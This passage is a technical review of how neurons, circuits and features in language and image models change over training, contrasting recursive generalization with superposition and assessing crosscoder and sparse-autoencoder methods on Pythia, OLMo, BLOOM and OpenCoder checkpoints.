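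Tigges and colleagues began measuring only after all the types of head they were looking for had appeared, so their results don't conflict with Dahiya and Blondin's. Pythia-160M performs worst at step 2,000, after about 4 billion tokens, when the name-mover heads are only just emerging. The model copies the wrong name at that point because part of the later method is still missing. Tigges and colleagues also derived their tests from the finished circuit, so the tests can show whether the model uses that circuit's method, but not what else it does.

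Even if a model's method is stable for most of training, the circuit may matter less at the end. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found that in OLMo-2-1B, the circuit for the same task had a necessity of 50–70% from 9 billion tokens until the end of the main training stage. After a short final stage with selected data and a falling learning rate, its necessity was 9–13%. The model may still have been using those components, because others may take over when researchers remove them.

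A circuit's influence can also vary while its structure changes gradually. *Emergence and Localisation of Semantic Role Circuits in LLMs* (Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas, 2025) examines how models use words that show a noun's part in an event. For example, after "The courier delivered the package to the", a destination such as "office" fits, but if "with the" replaces "to the", something like "truck" fits. The paper identifies the heads and MLP blocks behind such predictions at successive checkpoints of Pythia-1B. The circuits' size changed smoothly, but their ability to reproduce the model's performance on their own rose and fell, especially for phrases about who benefits from an action.

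Aljaafari and colleagues conclude that a circuit's structure settles before the model comes to depend on it, but their timings don't support this well. For phrases about instruments, removing the circuit already harmed performance at step 32, but its structure didn't settle until step 128. For phrases about time, the steps were 512 and 5,000. The earliest of these measurements may also be unreliable, because they compare the circuit with a model that can do very little. Yao and colleagues similarly left out their earliest head scores because dividing by an agreement gap close to zero gives unstable results.

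### Specialisation in factual recall

*Time Course MechInterp*, by Hakimi and colleagues, reports that the attention heads and feed-forward blocks OLMo-7B uses to recall facts become more specialised during training. This doesn't show what happened to a block's neurons. Individual neurons may have started responding to fewer inputs, neurons for other kinds of fact may have become weaker, or later layers may have stopped using some of the block's output.

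The tests that Yao and colleagues used for agreement would also work here. At each checkpoint, a researcher could swap one neuron's activation between "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is". If the activation still distinguished France from Italy in the same way, but the swap no longer moved the model from "Paris" towards "Rome", the neuron would have kept its response but lost its role in recalling capitals. Repeating the swap with questions about languages or currencies could then show whether the neuron had taken on a different job.

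## Do neurons spread to related meanings as they train?

In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, proposed a general account of how a neuron comes to have several meanings, through a process he calls recursive generalization. In his account, a neuron begins with one meaning and starts responding to related things, and these new responses can spread in the same way. This is broadening, with the added claim that the new responses are related to the old ones.

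Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi quotes Cammarata's main example. A neuron in a language model detected the letters "iy", then grew to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself". The last phrase doesn't contain "iy", so someone who saw only the first and last meanings would find no connection.

The step from "diy" to "do it yourself" is more clearly broadening than the step from "iy" to "diy", because "diy" and "do it yourself" share a meaning but very few letters. "Diy" contains "iy", so a neuron that detects those letters might respond to "diy" from the start. Whether it does depends on how the model divides text into tokens, because a model that reads "diy" as a single token doesn't receive its letters as separate inputs.

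The order in which a neuron learns its meanings also matters, and only earlier checkpoints can show it. A finished neuron that responds to all three strings would look the same if it had started with "do it yourself" or learned all three at once. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* compares a neuron's meanings to layers of sediment that build up during training, but a finished neuron's responses don't show when it learned each meaning, and a weak response isn't necessarily a recent one. The essay's best-known evidence comes from finished models, so it is better evidence of what neurons mean at the end of training than of how they acquired those meanings.

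### The cat and car neuron

Neuron 4e:55 belongs to InceptionV1, an image network that Google built in 2014. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* quotes an early description of it as responding to cat faces, fronts of cars and cat legs. Cammarata helped write the 2020 paper that made 4e:55 the standard example of a polysemantic neuron.

He now thinks the neuron detects a V shape, which appears in both a cat's pointed face and the front of a car seen at an angle. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that the neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and that round shapes inhibit it. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* adds that it responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after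 all* reports that it does not respond to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

The neuron's responses to flames and pool tables are better evidence than its responses to cats and cars, because the old label gives no reason to expect them. The dobermann is useful too, since a neuron for animal faces in general should have responded to it. But these examples don't show that the V shape explains the whole response. If the neuron responds more strongly to a cat's face than to an equally sharp V in a flame, it detects something about cats as well. The cat legs in the original description also need an explanation. One could test this by comparing the neuron's responses to plain drawings of a V with its responses to cats and cars with the V shape removed. Head Topics reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which have the V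 shape in common.

Even if the new label is right, this neuron may not be an example of recursive generalization. If it detected V shapes from early in training, it never spread from cats to cars, and researchers described it badly. Cammarata says a neuron can seem to have unrelated meanings because of poor tools, poor explanations or poor learning by the network, as well as recursive generalization or superposition, the rival account. To count as recursive generalization, the neuron would have to respond to one kind of V-shaped object at an early checkpoint and to others only later.

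He describes a similar surprise in a recent language model. One neuron was active mostly on "pr", but also on Bengali text and on web addresses in Base64, a code that writes data as letters and digits. When he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, he found "pr" in both.

The neuron can respond to "pr" in Base64 without decoding it. Base64 turns every three characters into four, and if "pr" and another lowercase letter fill one of these groups of three, the result always begins with "cHJ". The neuron only needs to respond to "cHJ" as well as "pr", and the model could have learned the connection from similar contexts. That would fit recursive generalization well, but we can't tell from the finished neuron whether it responded to "pr" first.

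### An audit of finished models

To find out how common neurons with a single meaning are, Cammarata audited Qwen3-32B, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba. He counted poles instead of neurons. A pole is the positive or negative end of a neuron's range, which matters because gated neurons can have strongly negative activations. His preliminary estimates, as thezvi quotes them, are:

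| What the pole does | Share of poles |
|---|---|
| One main job, often with small related offshoots | About 90% |
| Two related jobs | About 7% |
| Not yet understood | About 2–4% |

Counting poles rather than neurons makes the result look somewhat cleaner. If 90% of poles have one main job and a neuron's two poles are independent, only 81% of neurons have one main job at each pole. Those two jobs may also be unrelated. For example, a neuron that is positive on cooking and negative on tax law would count as two poles with one job each.

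Cammarata also returned to GPT-2 XL, an older model with 307,200 neurons. In 2023, while at OpenAI, he could interpret only 1.7% of them. Hindustan Times reports that with modern AI tools he now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500, with a sampling error of only about four percentage points. The model's weights haven't changed since 2023, so the whole increase comes from better tools or a different standard for what counts as a meaning. Mowshowitz similarly says that the 1.7% for GPT-2 XL and the 90% for the newer model aren't directly comparable.

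The essay reports similar results for much larger models, including Kimi K3, and suggests that larger models have narrower neurons. This trend doesn't favour recursive generalization over the older theory. If concepts share neurons because there are too few neurons, they should also share less in a model with more neurons.

### When does a neuron have one meaning?

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that the essay's definition of a single-meaning neuron is too loose. According to IBTimes UK, he found the work interesting but thought several of its examples still looked polysemantic.

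Cammarata proposes a generous definition, in which several meanings in one neuron count as a single group because the network treats them as similar. By this rule, the "iy" neuron has one meaning, although a researcher who didn't know about "diy" would list at least two. Nanda and Cammarata could therefore agree about every activation of a neuron and still disagree about whether it is polysemantic. The revision of 30 October doesn't settle this, because the two definitions differ on cases like a neuron that detects V shapes, cats and cars.

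*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, offers some support for a broad definition of "related". It describes a concept as a distinct unit of information that can recur in different contexts, and points out that a network may use concepts people have no name for. Two things that look unrelated to a person may therefore belong to one concept in the network. However, this makes the claim that neurons spread to related meanings hard to refute, because failing to find a common concept never proves that there isn't one.

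A related problem is that people are good at finding connections, even coincidental ones. Hyperdimensional illustrates Cammarata's idea with an invented neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles, warships and insulin, among other things. Italy manufactures or grows all of these seemingly unrelated things. But it also produces thousands of others, so a neuron that detected Italian products should respond to far more than the things on the list. If it doesn't respond to Italian cheese or shoes, the connection to Italy is probably a coincidence.

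The annotators in Bolukbasi and colleagues' study of BERT found a pattern in 14% of random sets of sentences, and a language model with wide knowledge might find one more often. To measure how often this happens, a researcher can mix examples from different neurons, give the mixed lists to the same labeller and count how many receive a single meaning. The 90% for real neurons would be impressive if only 5% of the mixed lists received one, but not if 60% did. Each label should also predict its neuron's response to new inputs, including inputs that activate it only moderately.

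Nanda's other objection, as Hindustan Times describes it, is that even with a correct label, researchers may not be able to guarantee that they know everything a neuron does. In his example, a neuron for pointed objects could do something quite different in combination with another neuron. Cammarata's view has moved in this direction. Hyperdimensional quotes him as saying that he used to think of neurons as nouns and now thinks of them more as control flow, with each neuron letting some information through and keeping the rest out. If so, a list of what activates a neuron would not fully describe its function, even if everything on the list were related.

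The essay is explicitly a working hypothesis. According to Exame's *Uma nova teoria pode ajudar a decifrar o 'pensamento' da IA* (2026), Cammarata separates his observations from his explanations and his more speculative hopes, and a technical paper with the language model experiments is still to come.

### The older explanation

Superposition was the leading explanation of polysemantic neurons before this essay, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* still gives it as a main cause. A network has far more concepts to represent than neurons, so it represents each concept as a pattern over several neurons and lets the patterns overlap. Unrelated concepts can share a neuron because they rarely occur together.

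Astral Codex Ten shows how one neuron can respond to unrelated concepts, using an example in which two neurons, A and B, represent five concepts. An activation of 0.5 for A and 0 for B means "dog", 1 for A and 0.5 for B means "apple", and 0.5 for both means "heart". Neuron A therefore responds to dogs, apples and hearts, though these have nothing in common. The two activations together still distinguish the concepts, as long as only one is present. If a picture shows both a dog and a heart, the activations add up to 1 for A and 0.5 for B, so the network misidentifies them as an apple.

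This mistake does little harm if it is rare. Suppose dogs and hearts each appear in 1% of pictures, independently of each other. At least one appears in about 2% of pictures, but both appear in only 0.01%, so the network benefits from representing them about 200 times as often as it risks confusing them. If they usually appeared together, the harm from confusing them would outweigh the benefit of sharing.

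Superposition predicts that concepts that share a neuron will tend not to occur together. Recursive generalization often predicts the opposite, because related things such as wolves and snow tend to appear in the same pictures. But some closely related concepts seldom occur together. "Dog" and its French equivalent "chien" rarely appear in the same sentence, so if a neuron responds to both, co-occurrence alone can't show which explanation is right.

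### What each account predicts for a profile

Suppose a neuron in an image model responds only to dogs at an early checkpoint. The table shows invented profiles for what it might look like later:

| | Dogs | Wolves | Snowy forests | Typewriters | Bridges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Recursive generalization, middle | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Recursive generalization, late | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
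| Superposition, late | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The usual measures can't distinguish the two late profiles. Both have a selectivity index of 0.56, an entropy of 1.52 bits and a correlation of 0.75 with the early profile, because they contain the same numbers in a different order. The neuron has broadened in both cases, and the profiles differ only in which new stimuli it responds to.

A researcher has to choose a measure of how related stimuli are before looking at the neuron, because it is too easy to find a connection afterwards. For each stimulus the neuron starts responding to, the researcher would measure its similarity to the closest stimulus the neuron already responded to, then do the same for equally common stimuli that the neuron did not add. If recursive generalization is correct, the added stimuli should be clearly more similar to the earlier ones.

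The middle checkpoint matters because snowy forests have little to do with dogs but are related to wolves. If the neuron later stopped responding to wolves, its profile would contain only dogs and snowy forests, which would look like superposition. The test must compare each new response with what the neuron responded to just before, so it works best with closely spaced checkpoints.

Superposition is less specific about when a neuron gains its responses. A neuron could respond to two unrelated things from the start of training because of its random initial weights, or it could add the second later, when the network runs short of neurons. A finding that neurons tend to gain responses gradually would therefore fit both accounts.

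Neurons could plausibly spread to related meanings because networks often represent related inputs in similar ways. A neuron is active when the input matches its key vector, so a neuron for dogs may already respond slightly to wolves, and training can strengthen this weak response if it is useful. In networks whose non-linear function replaces negative numbers with zero, an input that doesn't activate a neuron at all can't directly adjust that neuron's incoming weights, which makes it harder for the neuron to start responding to something completely new. But random weights also produce some weak responses to unrelated inputs, and training could strengthen those instead.

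### Looking for branches in OpenCoder

Wilam used the OpenCoder checkpoints to test a version of Cammarata's idea called "branching", in which a neuron's meaning widens to include related constructs while its response to the original construct weakens. The test checked whether neurons' responses to related constructs rose as they left a construct's carrier set.

Constructs counted as related if they shared a token, as a `for` loop and a list comprehension do, or belonged to the same grammatical family. Both criteria were fixed in advance. For grammatical families, increases were no more common than expected by chance. For shared tokens, they were more common than expected before the correction for prompt wording, but not after it. Wilam concludes that the data don't support branching.

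The result for grammatical families is more informative than the one for shared tokens. All 49 pairs of constructs related by a token also have that token in their basic prompts, so these prompts can't show whether a neuron has spread to a related construct or is responding to the same word. The below-chance corrected figures for shared tokens are therefore weak evidence in either direction.

A larger problem is that the test covers only neurons that leave a carrier set. Cammarata compares a neuron to a branch that sprouts smaller branches, and a branch doesn't usually disappear when it sprouts. If a neuron began to respond to `while` but kept responding strongly to `for`, it would stay in the carrier set for `for`, and the test would miss it. The negative result is therefore evidence against neurons leaving one construct for a related one, but not against neurons adding related constructs.

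Wilam examined three pairs of checkpoints from the first 84 billion tokens, but the earliest came after 4.19 billion, when the carrier sets were already well defined. If neurons spread to related meanings mostly while they are first learning a construct, these checkpoints are too late to show it. The stimuli were also all Python constructs, so they would not reveal a neuron that spread from `for` loops to the English word "repeat".

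The same public data would allow a better test. A researcher could take the neurons that remained carriers of a construct between two checkpoints, list the constructs they had begun to respond to, and check whether more of these were related to the original construct than expected by chance. This would test for growth in the neurons where recursive generalization predicts it.

### The same meaning in another form

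OpenCoder does show one sign of spreading, as the carrier sets of the indented and unindented `for` tokens grew more similar. Wilam reports that the model's input vectors for such pairs are as unrelated as those for random tokens, so the similarity must come from how the model uses them. By the end of training, the overlap for these pairs ranged from 44% of the maximum (`match`) to 71% (`try`). Wilam calls this increase in similarity the only direction of change the study measures cleanly.

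This resembles the step from "diy" to "do it yourself", because two forms with the same role come to activate the same neurons. But the result measures the overlap between sets of neurons, which would rise if neurons spread, meaning that those for one form began to respond to the other. It would also rise without spreading if neurons that responded to only one form dropped out and others took their place.

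*Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* (Frederick Riemenschneider and Anette Frank, ACL 2025) comes closer to tracking individual neurons. Besides growing overlap between languages in BLOOM, it reports particular neurons that became increasingly reliable predictors of the same concept in several languages. A neuron that first predicts a concept in Spanish and later also in English has clearly spread to a related meaning. Showing this requires the neuron's early responses in each language, because a neuron that was equally unreliable in both and improved in both has become better at detecting the concept but has not spread.

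These results also suggest a narrower version of recursive generalization, in which neurons may spread readily across different ways of expressing one thing but not from one thing to a similar one. Forms that play the same role seem to come together, while most pairs of different Python constructs came to share fewer carriers. Visual networks may differ, since most of the concept changes that Zhou and colleagues found after retraining were between things that looked alike.

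### Where removed concepts return

In an older experiment, reported in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (2024), Michelle Lo, Shay Cohen and Fazl Barez removed the neurons most important for a concept from small language models and then trained the models further. The models soon recovered their performance, and the concept reappeared in other neurons.

The new neurons had often already responded to something similar, and some combined the old meaning with the new one. Recursive generalization would predict this, while superposition gives no particular reason to expect it. But the researchers had just removed the network's neurons for a concept, so any neuron that could quickly replace them would improve the network a lot, and one with a similar meaning could do so sooner. In ordinary training, the old neurons still work, so adding a related meaning to another neuron may help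 much less.

*Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026) reports that MLP neurons specialise, but a neuron can become more specialised overall while also spreading to a related meaning. Suppose its responses to dogs, wolves, cars and bridges are 0.4, 0, 0.3 and 0.3 early in training and 0.8, 0.3, 0 and 0 later. Its selectivity index has risen from 0.33 to 0.78, but it has also started responding to wolves. We therefore can't conclude from a rising index that a neuron hasn't spread, or from a new response to a related meaning that it has become less selective overall.

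## Does the answer change if features are followed instead of neurons?

In Wilam's study of OpenCoder, a linear probe could still identify Python constructs almost perfectly while the neurons that responded most strongly to them kept changing. The network may keep the feature (the direction in activation space that represents a construct) while that direction turns towards other neurons.

Suppose a layer has only two neurons and represents "dog" along the direction (1, 0). A picture of a dog then activates neuron 1 at a strength of 1 and neuron 2 not at all. Later in training, the direction changes to (0.71, 0.71), so the same picture activates both neurons at 0.71. Someone who follows the neurons will see neuron 1's response weaken by 29% and neuron 2 begin to respond to dogs.

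To measure the feature, we multiply each neuron's activation by the matching entry of the feature's direction and add the products. The old direction gives 0.71 × 1 + 0.71 × 0 = 0.71, so the feature seems to have weakened. The new direction gives 0.71 × 0.71 + 0.71 × 0.71, which is 1 apart from rounding, so a researcher who knows it recovers the feature fully. If the feature's direction turned to (0, 1), the old direction would give 0 and a different neuron would be the dog neuron, but the layer would still represent dogs as well as before.

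### One list of features for many checkpoints

A feature whose direction has changed is the same feature only in the sense that the same inputs activate it, so following it requires a method that recognises features by those inputs. Researchers usually look for features in a single checkpoint with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to express a layer's activations as a sum of a few features from a long list. But if they train a separate SAE on each checkpoint, the lists will be in different orders, which creates the same matching problem as with neurons from separate training runs.

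A crosscoder avoids this by learning one list for several checkpoints at once. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, adapted the method to the study of training. It works in four steps:

1. Run the same text through every checkpoint and record the layer's activations on each token.
2. Multiply each checkpoint's activations by a separate set of encoder weights, add the results and set weak values to zero. This gives one list of feature activations for the token, most of them zero.
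3. For each checkpoint, multiply every feature's activation by that checkpoint's own direction for the feature, and add everything up. The sum should reproduce the checkpoint's original activations.
4. Adjust all the weights to reduce the reconstruction error plus a penalty on active features, which is larger for longer directions.

In symbols, the second and third steps are

$$f(x)=\sigma\!\left(\sum_{\theta} W^{\theta}\mathbf{a}^{\theta}(x)+\mathbf{b}\right) \qquad\qquad \hat{\mathbf{a}}^{\theta}(x)=\sum_i f_i(x)\,\mathbf{d}_i^{\theta}+\mathbf{c}^{\theta}$$

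where **a**^θ(*x*) is the activation of checkpoint θ on token *x*, *W*^θ holds the encoder weights, *f*ᵢ(*x*) is the activation of feature *i*, and **d**ᵢ^θ is its direction at that checkpoint. The vectors **b** and **c**^θ are constants. The feature activation *f*ᵢ has no θ because all checkpoints share it.

If a checkpoint doesn't contain a feature, a long direction there would only add error and increase the penalty, so training shrinks it to almost nothing. For the dog feature, the directions might be:

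| Checkpoint | Direction | Length | Cosine similarity with the last direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (0.01, −0.01) | 0.01 | 0 |
| Middle | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.71 |
| Last | (0.71, 0.71) | 1 | 1 |

The length of the direction shows that the feature appeared between the first and middle checkpoints. The direction then turned by 45 degrees between the middle and last checkpoints (a cosine of 0.71). The angle at the first checkpoint means little, because the direction is too short there to represent a feature.

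Ge and colleagues checked whether the length of a feature's direction measures the feature's presence. They trained linear probes to predict, from each checkpoint's activations, whether a given feature was active. The probes' errors had an average correlation of −0.87 with direction length, so features with longer directions tended to be easier for the probes to detect. But length also depends on the overall scale of the activations, so if nearly all directions grow together, the layer may only have become more active.

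### When features appear and how they turn

Ge and colleagues applied this to a middle layer of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They used 32 checkpoints, 20 of them from before step 10,000, and trained crosscoders with up to 98,304 features for the smaller model and 32,768 for the larger one.

Some features existed in the randomly initialized network, weakened and recovered around step 128, and then slowly faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000 and peaked at different times after that. In the larger model, features that respond to the preceding token appeared between about steps 1,000 and 5,000. Features that respond to repeated sequences, which help the model copy what followed the first time, mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. More complex features tended to peak later, but the correlation was only 0.31 across 100 features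 that a language model rated for complexity, so peak time accounts for about a tenth of the variation in the complexity ratings.

Once formed, most features lasted. Ge and colleagues report that most were present at more than 60% of the checkpoints, counting a feature as present when its direction was longer than 0.3. That share is high because 11 of the 32 checkpoints come before step 1,000, so even a feature that forms at that step and lasts until the end is present at only 21, or 66%.

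The directions also seem to turn sharply around step 1,000, with those before and after it almost at right angles. Afterwards they turn more gradually, which fits the two-neuron example, and the final directions still resemble those from just after step 1,000. The sharp turn may not be real, because these features only begin to form around step 1,000. Their earlier directions are probably very short and close to arbitrary, as in the first row of the table above, and two random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are nearly always almost at right angles. Repeating the measurement with only features that already had a substantial length before step 1,000 would show whether established features really turned.

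Features can also change in importance while the task stays the same. For sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", features for plural nouns appeared first in Pythia-160M, followed by features that mark the phrase between the subject and the verb. Three of these later features were each the largest contributor to the right verb at different points in training. Yao and colleagues similarly saw one attention head gradually replace another in Pythia-1B's circuit for agreement.

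### When a feature matters

A feature may exist at a checkpoint without helping the model with a particular task. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2026), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, therefore measured each feature's effect on subject–verb agreement. The indirect effect (IE) of a feature is the amount by which setting it to zero reduces the model's preference for the right verb over the wrong one, measured in log probabilities. Bayazit and colleagues estimate this effect from gradients and then calculate the share that belongs to each checkpoint, which they call the relative indirect effect (RelIE):

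$$\text{RelIE}_c=\frac{|\text{IE}_c|}{\sum_{c'}|\text{IE}_{c'}|}$$

If removing a feature reduces the preference by 0.5 at the first checkpoint, 0.3 at the second and 0.2 at the third, its RelIE is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). A value of (0, 0, 1) means the feature matters only at the last checkpoint.

The study covers Pythia-1B, OLMo-1B and BLOOM-1B, and like Ge and colleagues it decomposes the output of a middle transformer block. Each crosscoder has 16,384 features and compares only two or three checkpoints, which the researchers chose at points where accuracy or activations changed markedly. In Pythia, accuracy on most types of sentence rose from near chance after 128 million training tokens to above 90% after 4 billion, and then stayed about the same until the end at 286 billion. The features behind it continued to change:

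| What the feature detects | RelIE at 1 billion tokens | At 4 billion | At 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word part "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The noun "man" | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Most of the 100 features with the largest effects mattered at both 4 and 286 billion tokens, but many mattered at only one of those points. The feature for "man" was important early in training, almost irrelevant at 4 billion tokens and important again at the end. This resembles the neurons in OpenCoder that left a carrier set and later returned to it.

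Bayazit and colleagues conclude that models move from detecting particular tokens to detecting more abstract grammar. The table fits this conclusion, but the full list of features fits it less well. Of the nine top features specific to the end of Pythia's training, two detect new lines and one had no clear interpretation. In OLMo, three of the seven such features detect new lines.

In the multilingual model BLOOM, early features were often specific to one language, such as one that detected main verbs in English. Later in training, more features were shared by several languages. For number agreement, the ten most important features for each language overlapped most at the last checkpoint, especially among English, French, Spanish and Portuguese. Hindi shared fewer, and most of those detected punctuation or brackets. Riemenschneider and Frank found a similar growing overlap between languages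 among neurons in a smaller BLOOM model.

To test RelIE, the researchers ablated the ten most important features one at a time and compared the damage at the two checkpoints in each pair. The rank correlation between this comparison and RelIE was about 0.95 in both Pythia and OLMo. For a measure based on the lengths of the directions, the correlation was 0.79 in Pythia and 0.84 in OLMo. RelIE has an advantage here because it estimates the effect of the same ablation. Still, length is only a rough guide to a feature's use. For one kind of sentence and the earliest pair of Pythia checkpoints, the correlation with length was 0.32.

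RelIE uses absolute values, so it hides reversals. A feature that first pushes the model towards the wrong verb and later pushes equally hard towards the right one scores (0.5, 0.5), the same as a feature that helps equally both times. RelIE would miss a reversal like the one Dahiya and Blondin found in Pythia-160M. Bayazit and colleagues also set effects below 0.1 to zero within each batch of sentences, so a feature whose effect rose from 0.09 to 0.11 in every batch would go from 0 to 1 on this scale and appear entirely new. For both reasons, it's best to read the raw effects alongside RelIE.

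### False new features

A crosscoder's own training can make an old feature look new. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, using Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, before and after chat training. Their crosscoder used an L1 penalty, which grows in proportion to both a feature's activation and the length of its directions. In that crosscoder, 3,176 features seemed to exist only in the chat model, but most failed a closer check.

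One cause is what Minder and colleagues call complete shrinkage. If a feature is weaker in the base model, including it there may reduce the error by less than it adds to the penalty, so training shrinks the feature's direction for the base model to zero even though that model contains the feature. The other cause, latent decoupling, occurs when the base model's version of the feature is listed under a different entry or a combination of entries. The same concept can then appear twice, as one feature that vanished and another that emerged. Some of these pairs had exactly the same direction.

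Their check, latent scaling, takes a supposedly new feature's direction in the chat model and finds the strength at which it best explains the base model's activations. Dividing this by the best strength for the chat model gives a ratio near 0 for a new feature and near 1 for one equally present in both. If the strengths are 0.8 for the base model and 0.9 for the chat model, for example, the ratio is 0.89, so the feature isn't new. Applying the test separately to the reconstruction and to what it leaves out shows which of the two errors occurred.

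Minder and colleagues also replaced the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest feature activations in each batch and doesn't penalise length. Most of the features that then appeared to be new passed the check. They also had a larger effect on behaviour. The researchers took the base model's activations, added the half of these features that seemed most specific to chat, and ran the rest of the chat model on the result. This reduced the difference from the chat model's normal predictions by 50% over the first few tokens of a response. Adding the other half reduced it by only 6%.

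This error could affect the results of Bayazit and colleagues, who used an L1 penalty. RelIE doesn't solve the problem, because removing a feature has no effect at a checkpoint where the crosscoder's training has shrunk the feature's direction to zero. Some features that seem important at only one checkpoint could therefore have existed at the others too. Ge and colleagues used a penalty that levels off for strong activations but grows almost in proportion to weak ones. Their crosscoders may be less prone to this error, but they could still make a weak feature seem to appear later than it did.

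### False continuity

The opposite error is also possible, because an entry shared across checkpoints helps to reconstruct all of them, so training favours features that exist at every checkpoint. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, tested this on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one of two models. Every type of crosscoder they tried learned these exclusive concepts later than the shared ones.

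They reserve part of the list for each model and force those features to have a direction of exactly zero in the other model. This recovered more of the exclusive concepts but usually also mislabelled more shared ones as exclusive. They compared different models, such as Llama and Qwen, which differ much more than neighbouring checkpoints of one network do. So the bias towards shared features probably does the most harm when a crosscoder includes checkpoints from both the start and end of training.

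A shared entry doesn't even guarantee that the directions are related. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) reports that many features classed as shared between an ordinary model and a mixture-of-experts model had nearly perpendicular directions in the two models, and some had exactly opposite directions. Unrelated directions are unsurprising if the two models start from different random weights, even for the same concept. But between checkpoints of a single run, such a pair could look like one feature that changed direction sharply, when the crosscoder had actually joined two different things.

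The equation above has a more basic limit. It gives each feature one activation per token, shared across all checkpoints, so a crosscoder can show a feature appearing, changing direction and fading, but it can't show a feature switching from responding to dogs to responding to cars. In Ge and colleagues' version, a feature needs a stronger signal to count as active at checkpoints where its direction is shorter. It can therefore be active on more or fewer tokens at different checkpoints, but the ranking of tokens by how strongly they activate it stays the same. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that has begun to respond to different inputs.

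Ge and colleagues found an example of this in Pythia-160M, where three features all responded to long passages of repeated text. Each existed only during its own part of training, and one appeared abruptly as another vanished. Crosscoders with longer lists of features divided the concept into more such features, but almost every checkpoint after step 2,000 had exactly one of them. The researchers think the network was refining a single feature whose responses differed slightly at each stage. They describe such cases as rare and mostly limited to features that are active very often, but the number of features that appear and vanish depends partly on the length of the list.

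### Matching features without a shared list

Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, avoid the shared list by training separate SAEs on seven checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. They match features between neighbouring checkpoints if their activations on 20,000 tokens have a correlation of at least 0.5. Under this method, a feature's responses can change gradually, and a feature need not continue from one checkpoint to the next.

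Far fewer features than neurons last through training. In Pythia-160M, 43% of the quarter of features with the most varied activity at step 1,000 had an unbroken chain of matches to the end of training, compared with only 0.6% of the quarter with the least varied activity. Some of this loss must come from the method. Each SAE trained on 256,000 activations (4,000 batches of 64), while Ge and colleagues' crosscoders trained on 800 million tokens. Two short training runs may divide the same activations into different features, and a feature that is active on only 100 of the 20,000 tokens has an uncertain correlation. Training two SAEs on the *same* checkpoint and counting how many features match would give the method's noise ceiling.

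Stecher and colleagues found 51 features in Pythia-160M and 49 in Pythia-410M that were stable at four or more of the six checkpoints after the start. At step 1,000, these features' responses already resembled the final ones, but their directions were close to random and approached the final ones only later. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024) also followed the directions of SAE features in a version of Pythia-410M and describes them as approaching their final state in phases.

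The responses are stable early on partly because of the selection, since a feature counts as stable only if its responses match from one checkpoint to the next. The change in direction is better evidence, because the matching doesn't use directions. The researchers also reconstructed the final model's activations using the stable features' directions from step 1,000. The loss rose by 0.96 nats in Pythia-160M and 0.61 in Pythia-410M, slightly more than when they removed the features (0.90 and 0.52). As in the two-neuron example, the features still exist, but their old directions read them poorly.

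### What features can show about a neuron

None of these results shows what happened to a particular MLP neuron. Ge, Bayazit, Stecher and their colleagues all decomposed the residual stream, to which many neurons and attention heads contribute. Bayazit and colleagues use "neuron" to mean one coordinate of a block's output. A feature in the residual stream can change direction because different neurons now write it, or because the same neurons respond as before but their value vectors have changed. Features may also change by a different amount than neurons do, because a network can rotate its residual stream more freely than the activations inside an MLP block.

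Researchers can connect the two levels by training a crosscoder on the activations of MLP neurons instead. Each direction then has one entry per neuron, which shows how strongly that neuron responds when the feature is active. Suppose the two-neuron layer also represents cats, and both features turn by 45 degrees:

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Dog, early | 1 | 0 |
| Cat, early | 0 | 1 |
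| Dog, late | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Cat, late | −0.71 | 0.71 |

Each row is a feature's direction, and each column is a neuron's response profile, with features in place of stimuli. Both features are as strong as before and still easy to tell apart, since measuring "cat" on a picture of a dog gives −0.71 × 0.71 + 0.71 × 0.71 = 0. But neuron 2 now responds equally to cats and dogs, and neuron 1's response to cats has become negative. Following the features therefore shows that the layer has kept both concepts, while following the neurons shows that both neurons have changed what they respond to.

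The columns include only the responses that the crosscoder captures. In Bayazit and colleagues' comparison of three Pythia checkpoints, replacing the last checkpoint's activations with the crosscoder's reconstruction raised the model's loss by 0.54 nats, so the features left out much of what the model uses. If the crosscoder missed a neuron's new response, the neuron's column would look unchanged. Recording the neuron's own activations at the same checkpoints would show the new response.

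## Why do neurons keep changing after behaviour has settled?

Neuroscientists have seen in animals what Wilam found in OpenCoder, and they call it representational drift. The neurons that represent something change over days or weeks, while the animal's behaviour stays the same.

### A month in the mouse brain

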